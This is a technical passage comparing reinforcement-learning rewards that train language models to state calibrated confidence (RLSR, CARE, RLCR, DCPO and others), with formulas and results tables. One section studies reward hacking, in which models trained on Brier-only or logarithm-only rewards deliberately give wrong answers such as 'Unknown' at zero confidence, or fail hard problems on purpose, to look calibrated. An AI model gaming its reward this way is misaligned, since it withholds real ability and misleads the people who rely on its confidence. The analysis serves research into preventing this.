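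The results are also oddly uniform. For both Qwen models, comparing answers changed accuracy by exactly 0.030, and ECE and the Brier score by exactly 0.010, at all three levels of damage. Separately trained models seldom differ so evenly, so these figures need replication.

### Compare two prompts

An earlier method, CONQORD, compares each output with all the others in a batch. Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust LLMs*, first trained a reward model to score the quality $Q$ of a response. The confidence reward for output $i$ is then

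$$\sum_{j\ne i}(c_i-c_j)(Q_i-Q_j).$$

A pair of responses adds to the reward when the better response has the higher confidence and subtracts from it otherwise. The two responses can come from different prompts, so the team could replace $Q$ with the stored pass rate.

However, this reward doesn't fully preserve order. With the other confidences fixed, it is linear in $c_i$ with slope $n(Q_i-\bar Q)$, where $n$ is the number of outputs and $\bar Q$ is their average quality. The reward is therefore highest when confidence is 1 for every output above the average and 0 for every output below it. In the earlier example with pass rates of 0.125, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, the average is 0.55, so the reward would push confidence to 0 for the first three prompts and to 1 for the other two.

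With Llama-2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CONQORD cut ECE from 0.63 to 0.19 but raised the Spearman correlation between confidence and correctness only from 0.02 to 0.11. The model answered 24% of the questions correctly both before and after training, so lowering every confidence score would alone have improved ECE a lot. On a set of real search queries, CONQORD raised the correlation from 0.08 to 0.18, but an untrained baseline that combined several reasoned answers reached 0.30.

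Relative confidence estimation, a method from early 2025, requires no training. The model picks which of two questions it is more confident of answering correctly, and a rating system like the one used in chess turns many such choices into scores. The team could also train the model to make these choices, using the stored pass rates to identify the easier prompt in each pair.

The margin penalty can also be used between prompts. For two prompts with $\hat p_i>\hat p_j$, the team would penalise the model by

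$$\max\bigl(0,\;m_{ij}-(c_i-c_j)\bigr).$$

Unlike CONQORD's reward, this ranking reward keeps the confidence for a medium-difficulty prompt in the middle, because it has to stay below the confidence for easier prompts and above that for harder ones. It also has a usable gradient, so the team can train a plain probe with it directly. With nine possible labels and confidence limited to between 0 and 1, a fixed margin above 0.125 would be impossible to satisfy.

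If the team sets $m_{ij}=\hat p_i-\hat p_j$ and the batch includes labels of both 0 and 1, confidences between 0 and 1 avoid every penalty only when they equal the pass rates, so the ranking loss becomes a calibration loss.

Prompts with similar labels are often ranked in the wrong order. If true pass rates are evenly spread, a prompt with five right answers out of eight has a 32% chance of being harder than one with four. For seven against four, the chance is 7%. Leaving out pairs whose labels differ by one or two answers removes most of these mistakes.

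### Measure how well confidence supports deferral

Suppose the team accepts its most confident answer, then its two most confident answers, and so on until it has accepted them all. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average error rate over these steps:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the top } i}{i}.$$

The rough estimator from the first example ranks its four answers as right, wrong, right, wrong. The error rates among its top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so AURC, their average, is 0.33. The inflated estimator ranks both right answers first and gets 0.21, the best possible score when half the answers are wrong. AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking, and a more accurate model can have a lower AURC even if its confidence is less informative.

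AURC penalizes wrong answers most when they are ranked at the top. Rodriguez and Rohrbach give the example of two rankings of four answers, right-wrong-wrong-right and wrong-right-right-wrong. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, but the first has an AURC of 0.42 and the second 0.58.

Coverage at risk measures a single point on the curve. C@5 is the largest share of answers that the team can accept, starting from the most confident, with an error rate of at most 5%. The rough estimator's C@5 is 25%, because its second most confident answer is wrong. The inflated estimator's is 50%. The flat estimator's is 0%, because all four answers have the same score and the team must accept all of them or none.

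### Turn AURC into a reward

Luo and colleagues use AURC as the basis of RLSR (Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward). The first step is to work out how much each wrong answer adds to AURC. A wrong answer in position $j$ from the top belongs to the top $j$ answers, the top $j+1$ and so on up to all $N$. It adds $1/i$ to the error rate of the top $i$, so its total contribution to the sum is

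$$\frac1j+\frac1{j+1}+\dots+\frac1N.$$

If $r$ is the answer's rank counted from the lowest confidence, then $j=N-r+1$ and the weight is

$$\alpha_r=\sum_{i=N-r+1}^{N}\frac1i.$$

With five answers, the weights from lowest to highest confidence are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. The penalty for a wrong answer is about 11 times as large when it has the highest confidence as when it has the lowest.

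AURC penalises wrong answers but does not reward the model for raising its confidence in right ones. RLSR therefore gives a right answer a reward of $+\alpha_r$ and a wrong answer $-\alpha_r$. It computes the ranks over a pool of 48 prompts with 32 rollouts each and uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

This reward avoids the dilution that weakens Spearman in large pools, where the weight is close to $-\ln(1-r/N)$. That is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 2.30 at the start of the top tenth. Moving a correct answer from the middle to the start of the top tenth therefore raises its reward by about 1.6, whether the pool holds a thousand answers or a million.

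Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and, separately, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They compared RLSR with RLVR, which rewards only correct answers, and with RLCR, which adds a penalty for miscalibrated confidence. "Other tasks" in the table are kinds of dataset the model didn't train on.

| Method | HotpotQA: AURC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other tasks: AURC | Maths: AURC | Maths: ECE | Other tasks: AURC |
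|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

RLSR had the best AURC in every column, and RLCR had the best ECE. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, where the most confident tenth of RLSR's answers were 66% correct, compared with 54% for RLCR. With sampled answers and five random seeds, their AURC gap narrowed from 0.07 to 0.03 but was still larger than the variation between seeds.

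Better ranking seems to explain much of this gain. Among HotpotQA questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR. But using agreement among eight answers from the RLVR model as the confidence score gave an AURC of 0.37 on HotpotQA, better than RLSR's written confidence. A team that can generate eight answers per request may not need this training.

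Luo and colleagues also ran a deployment test on medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. They chose a confidence threshold on one set of questions and applied it to another. RLSR met the target with 78.9% accuracy, and RLCR missed it with 72.2%. However, RLSR's accepted answers covered only 3.0% of the 1,273 test questions (30 right out of 38), and RLCR's covered only 1.4% (13 right out of 18). These samples are too small to show that one method is better.

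### Reward confidence relative to a threshold

CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation), from Rodriguez and Rohrbach, targets coverage at risk. It sorts a pool of 384 answers by confidence. For a given error limit $r$, it finds the threshold $\tau_r$ that accepts the most answers without exceeding the limit. Each answer then earns

$$(2y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}(c-\tau_r)\,|c-\tau_r|^{2},$$

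where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Right answers earn a positive reward above the threshold and a negative one below it. For wrong answers the signs are reversed.

Suppose five answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the third and fifth are wrong. With an error limit of 0%, the team can accept the first two, so the threshold is 0.8. With a limit of 25%, it can accept the first four, so the threshold is 0.6. The wrong answer at 0.7 gets a reward of +0.01 under the 0% limit and −0.01 under the 25% limit. CARE adds up the rewards for seven limits between 0% and 25%.

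CARE also rewards the model for using varied scores. One reward is the uniqueness term from the discussion of ties. The other, the entropy reward, divides the scale into 100 bins and pays

$$\max(-1,\;1-100\,m),$$

where $m$ is the share of the pool in the answer's bin. An almost empty bin earns nearly 1, a bin with its fair share of 1% earns 0, and a bin with 2% or more earns −1. (CARE squares this value and keeps its sign.)

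The full reward also includes terms for correct answers, correct formatting and calibration. The weights are 0.5 for correctness and formatting, and 0.1 each for calibration, uniqueness, entropy and the seven coverage rewards combined. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that raising the coverage weight carelessly can teach the model to give terrible answers with a confidence of 0. This can happen because, with a threshold of 0.9, the formula gives 0.81 to a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 but only 0.01 to a right answer with a confidence of 1.

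### How CARE compares with the other rewards

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and HotpotQA. They adapted the RLSR and ORCE rewards to their setup. The separate classifier is a second model that predicts whether an answer from the RLVR model is right. C@5 and accuracy are percentages.

| Trained on | Method | C@5 | AURC | Accuracy | Other tasks: C@5 | Other tasks: AURC | Other tasks: accuracy |
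|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | RLVR | 0.0 | 0.310 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.501 | 49.5 |
| Maths | RLCR | 0.8 | 0.193 | 73.1 | 4.9 | 0.387 | 56.6 |
| Maths | RLSR, adapted | 0.0 | 0.217 | 72.7 | 0.0 | 0.510 | 43.9 |
| Maths | ORCE, adapted | 0.0 | 0.236 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.409 | 56.8 |
| Maths | Separate classifier | 33.6 | 0.128 | 73.7 | 1.5 | 0.452 | 52.5 |
| Maths | CARE | 42.4 | 0.125 | 73.1 | 15.9 | 0.377 | 53.6 |
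| HotpotQA | RLVR | 0.0 | 0.123 | 87.7 | 0.0 | 0.460 | 53.9 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 34.7 | 0.061 | 86.1 | 12.3 | 0.366 | 56.2 |
| HotpotQA | RLSR, adapted | 0.0 | 0.086 | 86.6 | 14.5 | 0.377 | 58.8 |
| HotpotQA | ORCE, adapted | 0.0 | 0.107 | 85.6 | 14.9 | 0.385 | 55.2 |
| HotpotQA | Separate classifier | 14.2 | 0.065 | 87.7 | 6.0 | 0.420 | 53.9 |
| HotpotQA | CARE | 74.7 | 0.044 | 87.6 | 23.6 | 0.332 | 58.0 |

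CARE has the highest C@5 and the lowest AURC of these methods in all four comparisons. The improvement over RLCR is much larger in C@5 than in AURC, partly because C@5 heavily penalises repeated scores. On one maths dataset, the adapted RLSR could accept none of the answers at a 15% error limit but 83.7% at 20%. Many answers probably shared its top score, so the team would have to accept or reject them all together. AUROC on maths, which was 0.84 for CARE and 0.68 for RLCR, is a fairer measure of how much the ranking improved.

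On maths, the separate classifier's AURC was nearly as good as CARE's, so it may suit a team that needs confidence only on familiar prompts. It did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires running a second model.

The results for RLSR and ORCE are weaker evidence about the original methods. The ORCE adaptation replaces the original training method with GRPO. Luo and colleagues trained a small number of added weights with RLSR, but the adaptation trains the whole model. RLSR beat RLCR on AURC in Luo and colleagues' experiments but lost to it in Rodriguez and Rohrbach's in-distribution tests. The difference could come from the training setup as much as from the reward.

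AURC values from the two papers aren't comparable either. For RLCR on the standard version of HotpotQA, Luo and colleagues report 0.46, while Rodriguez and Rohrbach report 0.061. Most of the gap is probably due to grading, since Luo and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer and Rodriguez and Rohrbach used a more lenient judge model.

CARE's C@5 also varies a lot between models. With Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model, it was 58.2% on HotpotQA but 0.7% on maths, averaged over two seeds. RLCR scored 0% on both. On unfamiliar tasks after HotpotQA training, RLCR did better than CARE (7.8% vs. 5.0%).

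Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths.

| Reward | Maths: C@5 | Maths: AURC | Other tasks: AURC | Other tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 42.4 | 0.125 | 0.377 | 53.6 |
| No calibration term | 40.3 | 0.121 | 0.369 | 56.5 |
| Only the 0% error limit | 33.1 | 0.127 | 0.368 | 53.7 |
| No coverage rewards | 16.3 | 0.193 | 0.415 | 55.7 |
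| No uniqueness reward | 30.2 | 0.132 | 0.335 | 59.7 |
| No entropy reward | 20.1 | 0.147 | 0.343 | 60.2 |

The coverage rewards had the largest effect on AURC, and the calibration term had little effect. Both variety rewards helped on maths, but removing either improved AURC and accuracy on other tasks. The paper gives no error bars for these runs, so small differences in the table may be noise.

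Pool size also mattered. C@5 on maths was 0% with only the 32 answers to a single prompt, 42.4% with 384 answers from one GPU, and 28.7% with 2,304 answers from six GPUs. Adding answers from earlier training steps, for pools of 5,000 or 10,000, brought it back to 0%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute the drop to the old answers, which no longer reflect what the model knows or how it states confidence. The team should therefore compute thresholds only from current confidences.

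### Replace the right-or-wrong label with a pass rate

RLSR and CARE both use answer-level labels, but the team can adapt them. Each reward is $(2y-1)$ times a number that depends on the confidence and the rest of the pool. If the model states its confidence before answering, whether a sampled answer is right doesn't depend on the stated number. Averaged over the model's answers, $y$ becomes the pass rate $p$, so the team can use

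$$(2\hat p-1)\,\alpha_r$$

for RLSR. A prompt with a stored pass rate of 0.75 earns half its rank weight. The same substitution works in CARE's formula once the thresholds are fixed.

CARE's thresholds also depend on the labels. The team can compute the thresholds by treating $1-\hat p$ as each prompt's error rate and averaging it over the accepted prompts. This is not exactly the same as using individual answers, because choosing the largest acceptable set is not linear in the labels. For example, with an error limit of 0%, the team could accept only prompts with eight right answers out of eight.

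### These rewards push each prompt to an extreme

The substitution also shows a problem with the incentives, which favor extreme confidence values. With the other prompts fixed, RLSR's weight $\alpha_r$ increases with rank, and CARE's coverage term increases with confidence. The best confidence is therefore the highest available when $p$ is above 0.5, because the factor $(2p-1)$ is positive, and the lowest available when $p$ is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every confidence has an expected reward of zero.

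Prompt 4 in the five-prompt example has a pass rate of 0.75, so it should rank fourth from the bottom, just below the prompt that the model always solves. The table shows the rewards for different confidences on prompt 4, with the other prompts' confidences fixed at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and a single CARE threshold of 0.6. The AURC column uses pass rates as labels and covers all five prompts.

| Confidence for prompt 4 | Rank from the bottom | Spearman | AURC of the pool | RLSR reward | CARE reward |
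|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.315 | 0.10 | −0.080 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.284 | 0.23 | −0.020 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.259 | 0.39 | −0.001 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.234 | 0.64 | +0.020 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.284 | 1.14 | +0.061 |

Spearman and AURC are best when prompt 4 is in its correct position, but the RLSR and CARE rewards are best when prompt 4 is at the top, even though that makes the ranking worse.

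RLSR has this problem even though AURC has the right optimum. When prompt 4 moves past prompt 5, prompt 5 drops a place and loses some of its reward. The pool's AURC includes that loss, but the reward for prompt 4 doesn't. Rewarding each candidate with the Spearman correlation for the whole batch avoids the problem, because that correlation includes the effect on the prompts the candidate passes.

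The problem also exists with answer-level labels, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right given all the information available to the model. An answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 95% chance would both get the highest average reward at maximum confidence. CARE's coverage reward pushes confidences to the extremes even on average. Rodriguez and Rohrbach criticise earlier rewards for pushing confidences to 0 and 1, but a squared-error reward does this only for individual samples, and its average is highest at $p$.

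Training can still order prompts usefully before their scores reach the extremes. The push on a score is proportional to $2p-1$, so it is nine times as strong at a pass rate of 0.95 as at 0.55, and the easier prompt's score may rise faster. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group would remove this difference. All candidates for a prompt share the factor $2\hat p-1$, so the division cancels its size. Prompts with labels of 0.625 and 1 would then get the same advantages for the same candidate ranks.

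### What CARE's variety rewards repair

CARE's variety rewards can restore the right order by giving less reward when many prompts share the same score. Suppose two prompts with pass rates of 0.95 and 0.55 both have a confidence of 1, and the model could lower either to 0.9, a score fewer prompts share. With a threshold of 0.6, this lowers the coverage term by 0.07 before multiplying by $2p-1$, and by 0.063 for the easy prompt and 0.007 for the hard one afterward. A small variety reward is therefore enough to move the hard prompt down while leaving the easy one at 1.

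The same reasoning applies to any two scores. If a prompt's total reward is larger at the higher score, the same is true for every prompt with a higher pass rate, because its coverage term increases more and the crowding is the same. So when no prompt's reward can be increased by changing its score alone, the prompts are in order of pass rate, apart from ties. This assumes the pool is large enough that changing one prompt's score barely affects the thresholds or the crowding.

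The ablations partly support this explanation. With the variety rewards and the calibration term but no coverage rewards, AURC on maths was 0.193, the same as for RLCR, so variety alone did little for the overall ranking. With the coverage rewards but no entropy reward, C@5 fell by more than half. Rodriguez and Rohrbach didn't test the coverage rewards with both variety terms removed. That test would show more directly whether the scores pile up at the extremes.

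The entropy reward makes the confidences harder to read as probabilities, because it favours an even spread across the scale whatever the true pass rates are. If the model always solves 70% of the prompts, the reward still pushes the confidences for most of those prompts away from 1. It also has as much weight as all seven coverage rewards combined, and moving a confidence from a crowded bin to an empty one can change it by almost 2. A confidence of 0.4 may mean only that about 40% of prompts have lower scores.

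### Reward the change in AURC

The team can fix the incentive more directly by using the Spearman procedure with the AURC of the whole pool, with a minus sign, as each candidate's reward. The AURC with pass rates as labels is

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{r_i}(1-\hat p_i),$$

where $r_i$ is prompt $i$'s rank by confidence. Suppose prompt $i$ moves from rank $r$ to rank $r+1$, just past prompt $j$. The two weights differ by $1/(N-r)$, so AURC falls by

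$$\frac{\hat p_i-\hat p_j}{N(N-r)}.$$

The reward rises only if prompt $i$ has the higher pass rate. The change in reward is largest at the top of the ranking, where $N-r=1$. In a pool of 64 prompts, correcting the order of the top two raises the reward 63 times as much as correcting the order of the bottom two, if both pairs have the same difference in pass rates.

Like Spearman, this reward shrinks in larger pools, and the same remedies apply. Mistakes near the bottom of the ranking will still have little effect, so Spearman is the better choice if the team also needs to sort its hardest prompts.

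Unlike Spearman, the new reward has the same expected value with noisy labels as with the true pass rates, even if some prompts have eight samples and others have 64. This is because it is linear in $\hat p$, whereas Spearman first converts the labels to ranks. With the new reward, the team could therefore draw extra samples for the prompts with eight right answers out of eight, where a 5% error limit requires finer distinctions than its current labels allow.

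Neither Luo and colleagues nor Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested this version. The algebra shows it has the right optimum, but the team would have to test whether it trains as well as RLSR or CARE.

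## Consider a calibration reward on the same labels

A ranking reward teaches the model which prompts it is more likely to solve, but the resulting scores may not work as probabilities. The team can instead reward the model for accurately stating its pass rate on each prompt. This reward scores one prompt at a time, so it needs no pool and avoids dilution.

### Rewards that are highest at the true pass rate

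A proper scoring rule is a reward for a stated probability that is highest, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. The two most common are the Brier reward and the logarithmic reward. For a stated confidence $c$ and a stored pass rate $\hat p$, they are

$$R_{\text{Brier}}=-(c-\hat p)^2,\qquad R_{\log}=\hat p\ln c+(1-\hat p)\ln(1-c).$$

If $\hat p$ equals the true pass rate $p$, their slopes in $c$ are

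$$2(p-c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}.$$

Both slopes are positive when $c$ is below $p$ and negative when it is above, so the best answer is $c=p$. As before, noise in $\hat p$ doesn't move this optimum. The team therefore doesn't have to use a ranking reward just because it only has prompt-level labels.

The two rules penalize errors differently. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.7, the model loses these amounts of reward by stating a different value.

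| Stated confidence | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 |

The Brier penalty depends only on the distance from the pass rate of 0.7, so confidences of 0.5 and 0.9 receive the same penalty. The logarithmic penalty rises steeply near 0 and 1, and is over nine times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5. It penalizes extreme underconfidence just as heavily, since at a pass rate of 0.3 the penalties for 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 match those for 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 here. At a confidence of exactly 1, the penalty is infinite for any prompt that the model sometimes fails, so the team should limit scores to a range such as 0.005 to 0.995.

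Unlike the Brier reward, the linear reward $-|c-\hat p|$ isn't proper. Suppose the model can't tell apart a group of prompts, of which 60% have a pass rate of 1 and 40% have a pass rate of 0.25. The expected Brier reward is highest when confidence equals the average pass rate, 0.7, but the expected linear reward is highest at the median, 1. With right-or-wrong labels, the linear reward pushes confidence to 1 whenever the chance of being right is above one half.

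### How the three rewards compare in training

*LoVeC* tested all three shapes on labels that resemble pass rates. The model writes a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer, and a fact-checker rates the sentence on the same scale against retrieved documents. *LoVeC* divided both numbers by 10 and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The table shows results on held-out questions from the same dataset, which covers people, things and topics from real chatbot conversations. The model scored either a fixed text or its own new text. The table uses a version of ECE for labels between 0 and 1.

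| Reward | Fixed text: Brier | Fixed text: ECE | Fixed text: Spearman | Own text: Brier | Own text: ECE | Own text: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.570 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.631 |
| Quadratic | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.551 | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.623 |
| Linear | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.543 | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.598 |

The logarithmic reward did best on every measure. The paper attributes this partly to it being a proper scoring rule, but the quadratic reward is one too, and it scored worse than the logarithmic reward even on the Brier score, which it optimises directly. The difference therefore probably comes from how well each model trained in its single epoch, perhaps because the logarithmic reward penalises large errors more. With one result per reward, the small gaps in Spearman correlation could be noise.

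The team could easily adapt the DPO version of *LoVeC* to stored pass rates. In *LoVeC*, each pair contains the same text twice, once with the fact-checker's ratings and once with different, random ratings, and DPO trains the model to prefer the copy with the fact-checker's ratings. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.75, the team could train the model to prefer a confidence of 0.75 to a different, random value. On fixed text, the DPO version of *LoVeC* had a Brier score of 0.060 and a Spearman correlation of 0.604, against 0.091 and 0.511 for supervised training alone.

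### RLCR also rewards right answers

The calibration rewards above assume that the answers stay the same. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trains the answers and the confidence together. Its reward is

$$R=y-(c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. For a model that answers correctly with probability $p$ and states $c=p$, the expected reward is

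$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

Raising $p$ from 0.4 to 0.7 raises this from 0.16 to 0.49, so the model always gains by answering better. Damani and colleagues proved that the reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with many others in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two maths datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of HotpotQA. They also ran some of the comparisons on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence from 0 to 100. The label was whether the answer was right.

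They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because earlier work had found that it biases confidence. The bias should matter less with stored pass rates, because all the candidates for a prompt then share one target, so the division changes how much the prompt counts but not which candidate is best.

The table shows a selection of the rewards for Qwen2.5-3B, trained and tested on BigMath.

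| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 67.4% | 0.317 | 0.53 |
| Brier only | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.01% | 0.005 | – |
| Logarithm only | $\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | 0.01% | 0.005 | – |
| Log-1 | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | 63.4% | 0.083 | 0.86 |
| Brier-2 | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | 67.1% | 0.039 | 0.84 |
| RLCR (Brier-1) | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 66.8% | 0.024 | 0.82 |
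| Brier-log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | 66.8% | 0.047 | 0.85 |

Compared with rewarding correctness alone, RLCR cut ECE from 0.317 to 0.024 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also raised AUROC from near chance to 0.82, so a calibration reward can greatly improve the ranking without comparing answers.

### How a model can be calibrated by answering wrongly

The Brier-only model has an almost perfect ECE and solves one problem in ten thousand. Without the added reward for correctness, a model that is right with probability $p$ and says so earns

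$$-p(1-p).$$

At $p=0.7$ this is −0.21. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 earns the highest possible reward, 0. It could also earn 0 by always being right and fully confident, but writing nonsense is much easier.

Most of the remaining ECE of 0.005 comes from how Tan and colleagues converted written scores to confidences. They mapped each score $n$ to $(n+0.5)/101$, so a written 0 became 0.00495. If the model writes 0 every time and is almost never right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by just under 0.005.

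The model can benefit from giving up only some of the time. Suppose it can solve a problem 40% of the time. Stating an honest confidence of 0.4 then earns −0.24. If it tries only a quarter of the time and writes nonsense otherwise, its pass rate falls to 10%, and stating 0.1 earns −0.09.

The same collapse occurred on all four datasets. With the Brier-only or logarithm-only reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was at most 0.03% at every level of difficulty. In some of the collapsed runs, the model simply answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. (In the CoCA experiments described earlier, training on confidence alone ruined the answers in the same way.)

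A reward for correctness prevents this only if it is large enough. With Brier-2, the expected reward for honest confidence is

$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1),$$

which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. The model therefore earns more by giving up on those problems. For Log-1, the corresponding threshold is about 0.65. Tan and colleagues tested both on a version of HotpotQA in which they removed two of the ten source passages for each question. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B.

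| Reward | Both relevant passages left | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easiest questions and more than half on the hardest. This partial loss is harder to notice than a complete collapse, because the model may still answer easy questions well and look better calibrated because it deliberately fails the hard ones. These failures also make right and wrong answers easier to separate, which may have contributed to Log-1's high AUROC on BigMath.

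Training doesn't always exploit this incentive. Brier-2 reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, but on BigMath it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even on the hardest third of the problems. *LoVeC* uses a logarithmic reward that would also be highest for false sentences with a confidence of 0, but the share of factual content was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after GRPO. The researchers also rewarded informative text and penalised drift from the original model, and either could have prevented a collapse.

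### Choose a reward that never favours a wrong answer

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards remove the incentive to fail. The reward must be a proper scoring rule that rises with confidence for right answers and falls with confidence for wrong ones. At the lowest confidence, it must be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one.

The failed rewards do not meet the last condition. With the Brier-only reward, a right answer earns $2c-1$ more than a wrong answer with the same confidence. This difference is negative below a confidence of 0.5, so the wrong answer earns more there. For Brier-2 the difference is $4c-1$, which is negative below 0.25. For RLCR it is $2c$, which is never negative.

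A smaller weight can also make the logarithmic reward safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied the logarithms by $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19. The difference then turns negative only at confidences below 1/203, and the lowest confidence their model could output was 1/202. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only for correctness.

They also derive safe rewards from a quiz in which the model may decline to answer. In a quiz with threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ and declining earns 0. Answering pays only when the chance of being right is above $t$. Now suppose there are quizzes for every threshold, with weights $w(t)$, and the model answers in each quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence. Its total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

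$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Setting $w(t)=2(1-t)$ gives exactly RLCR's reward. Setting $w(t)=1$ gives the Brier-log hybrid, which puts relatively more weight on high thresholds. A team that wants to accept only answers with at least a 95% chance of being right may therefore prefer the hybrid. With stored pass rates, the hybrid reward is

$$c+(1-\hat p)\ln(1-c).$$

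It is also highest at $c=\hat p$, and it always penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size. At a pass rate of 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047.

But a reward can meet all these conditions and still hurt accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, the hybrid's accuracy was 33% on easy problems, 23% on medium ones and 29% on hard ones, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for correctness alone. RLCR came much closer to correctness alone, at 51%, 38% and 40%. This may be because the extra reward for a right answer depends on the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer gets only 0.11 more than a wrong one under the hybrid and 0.2 more under RLCR, compared with 1 under correctness alone. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gets little extra reward for learning to solve them.

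### Train the answer and the confidence separately

The other remedy is to keep the confidence reward away from the answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, do this with a method called DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence earns

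$$-\left|\,c-\bigl(\lambda\hat p+(1-\lambda)y\bigr)\right|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers among the eight current rollouts for the prompt. Ma and colleagues set $\lambda=0.5$. If six of the eight answers are right, the target is 0.875 after a right answer and 0.375 after a wrong one.

DCPO standardises the two rewards separately within the group. Like CoCA, it applies each reward only to its own part of the output, so an answer isn't rewarded for being predictably wrong.

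Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on maths problems. The table shows averages over MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and AMC maths competitions. GRPO rewards only correctness, but its figures here come from a prompt that also asked the model for its confidence.

| Method | Label for the confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
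| GRPO | None | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Right or wrong | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Average of the two labels | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, pass rate only | Pass rate | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, right or wrong only | Right or wrong | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO without separate updates | Average of the two labels | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Removing the separate updates doubled ECE and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, which is good evidence that the separation itself helps. DCPO was also 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR, but this comparison should be read more cautiously because the model trained with GRPO scored three points lower when the prompt asked for confidence than when it didn't (57.4% against 60.4%). Compared with GRPO using the confidence prompt, RLCR was slightly more accurate on MATH-500 and both AMC tests. It was less accurate only on AIME, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on the 2024 problems and 24.1%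 against 28.3% on the 2025 ones.

Separate updates also helped on code. DCPO averaged 51.5% accuracy on three coding tests, about the same as GRPO's 51.4%, but its ECE was lower, at 0.175 compared with 0.287. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, RLCR scored 28.8%, while GRPO and DCPO both scored about 36%.

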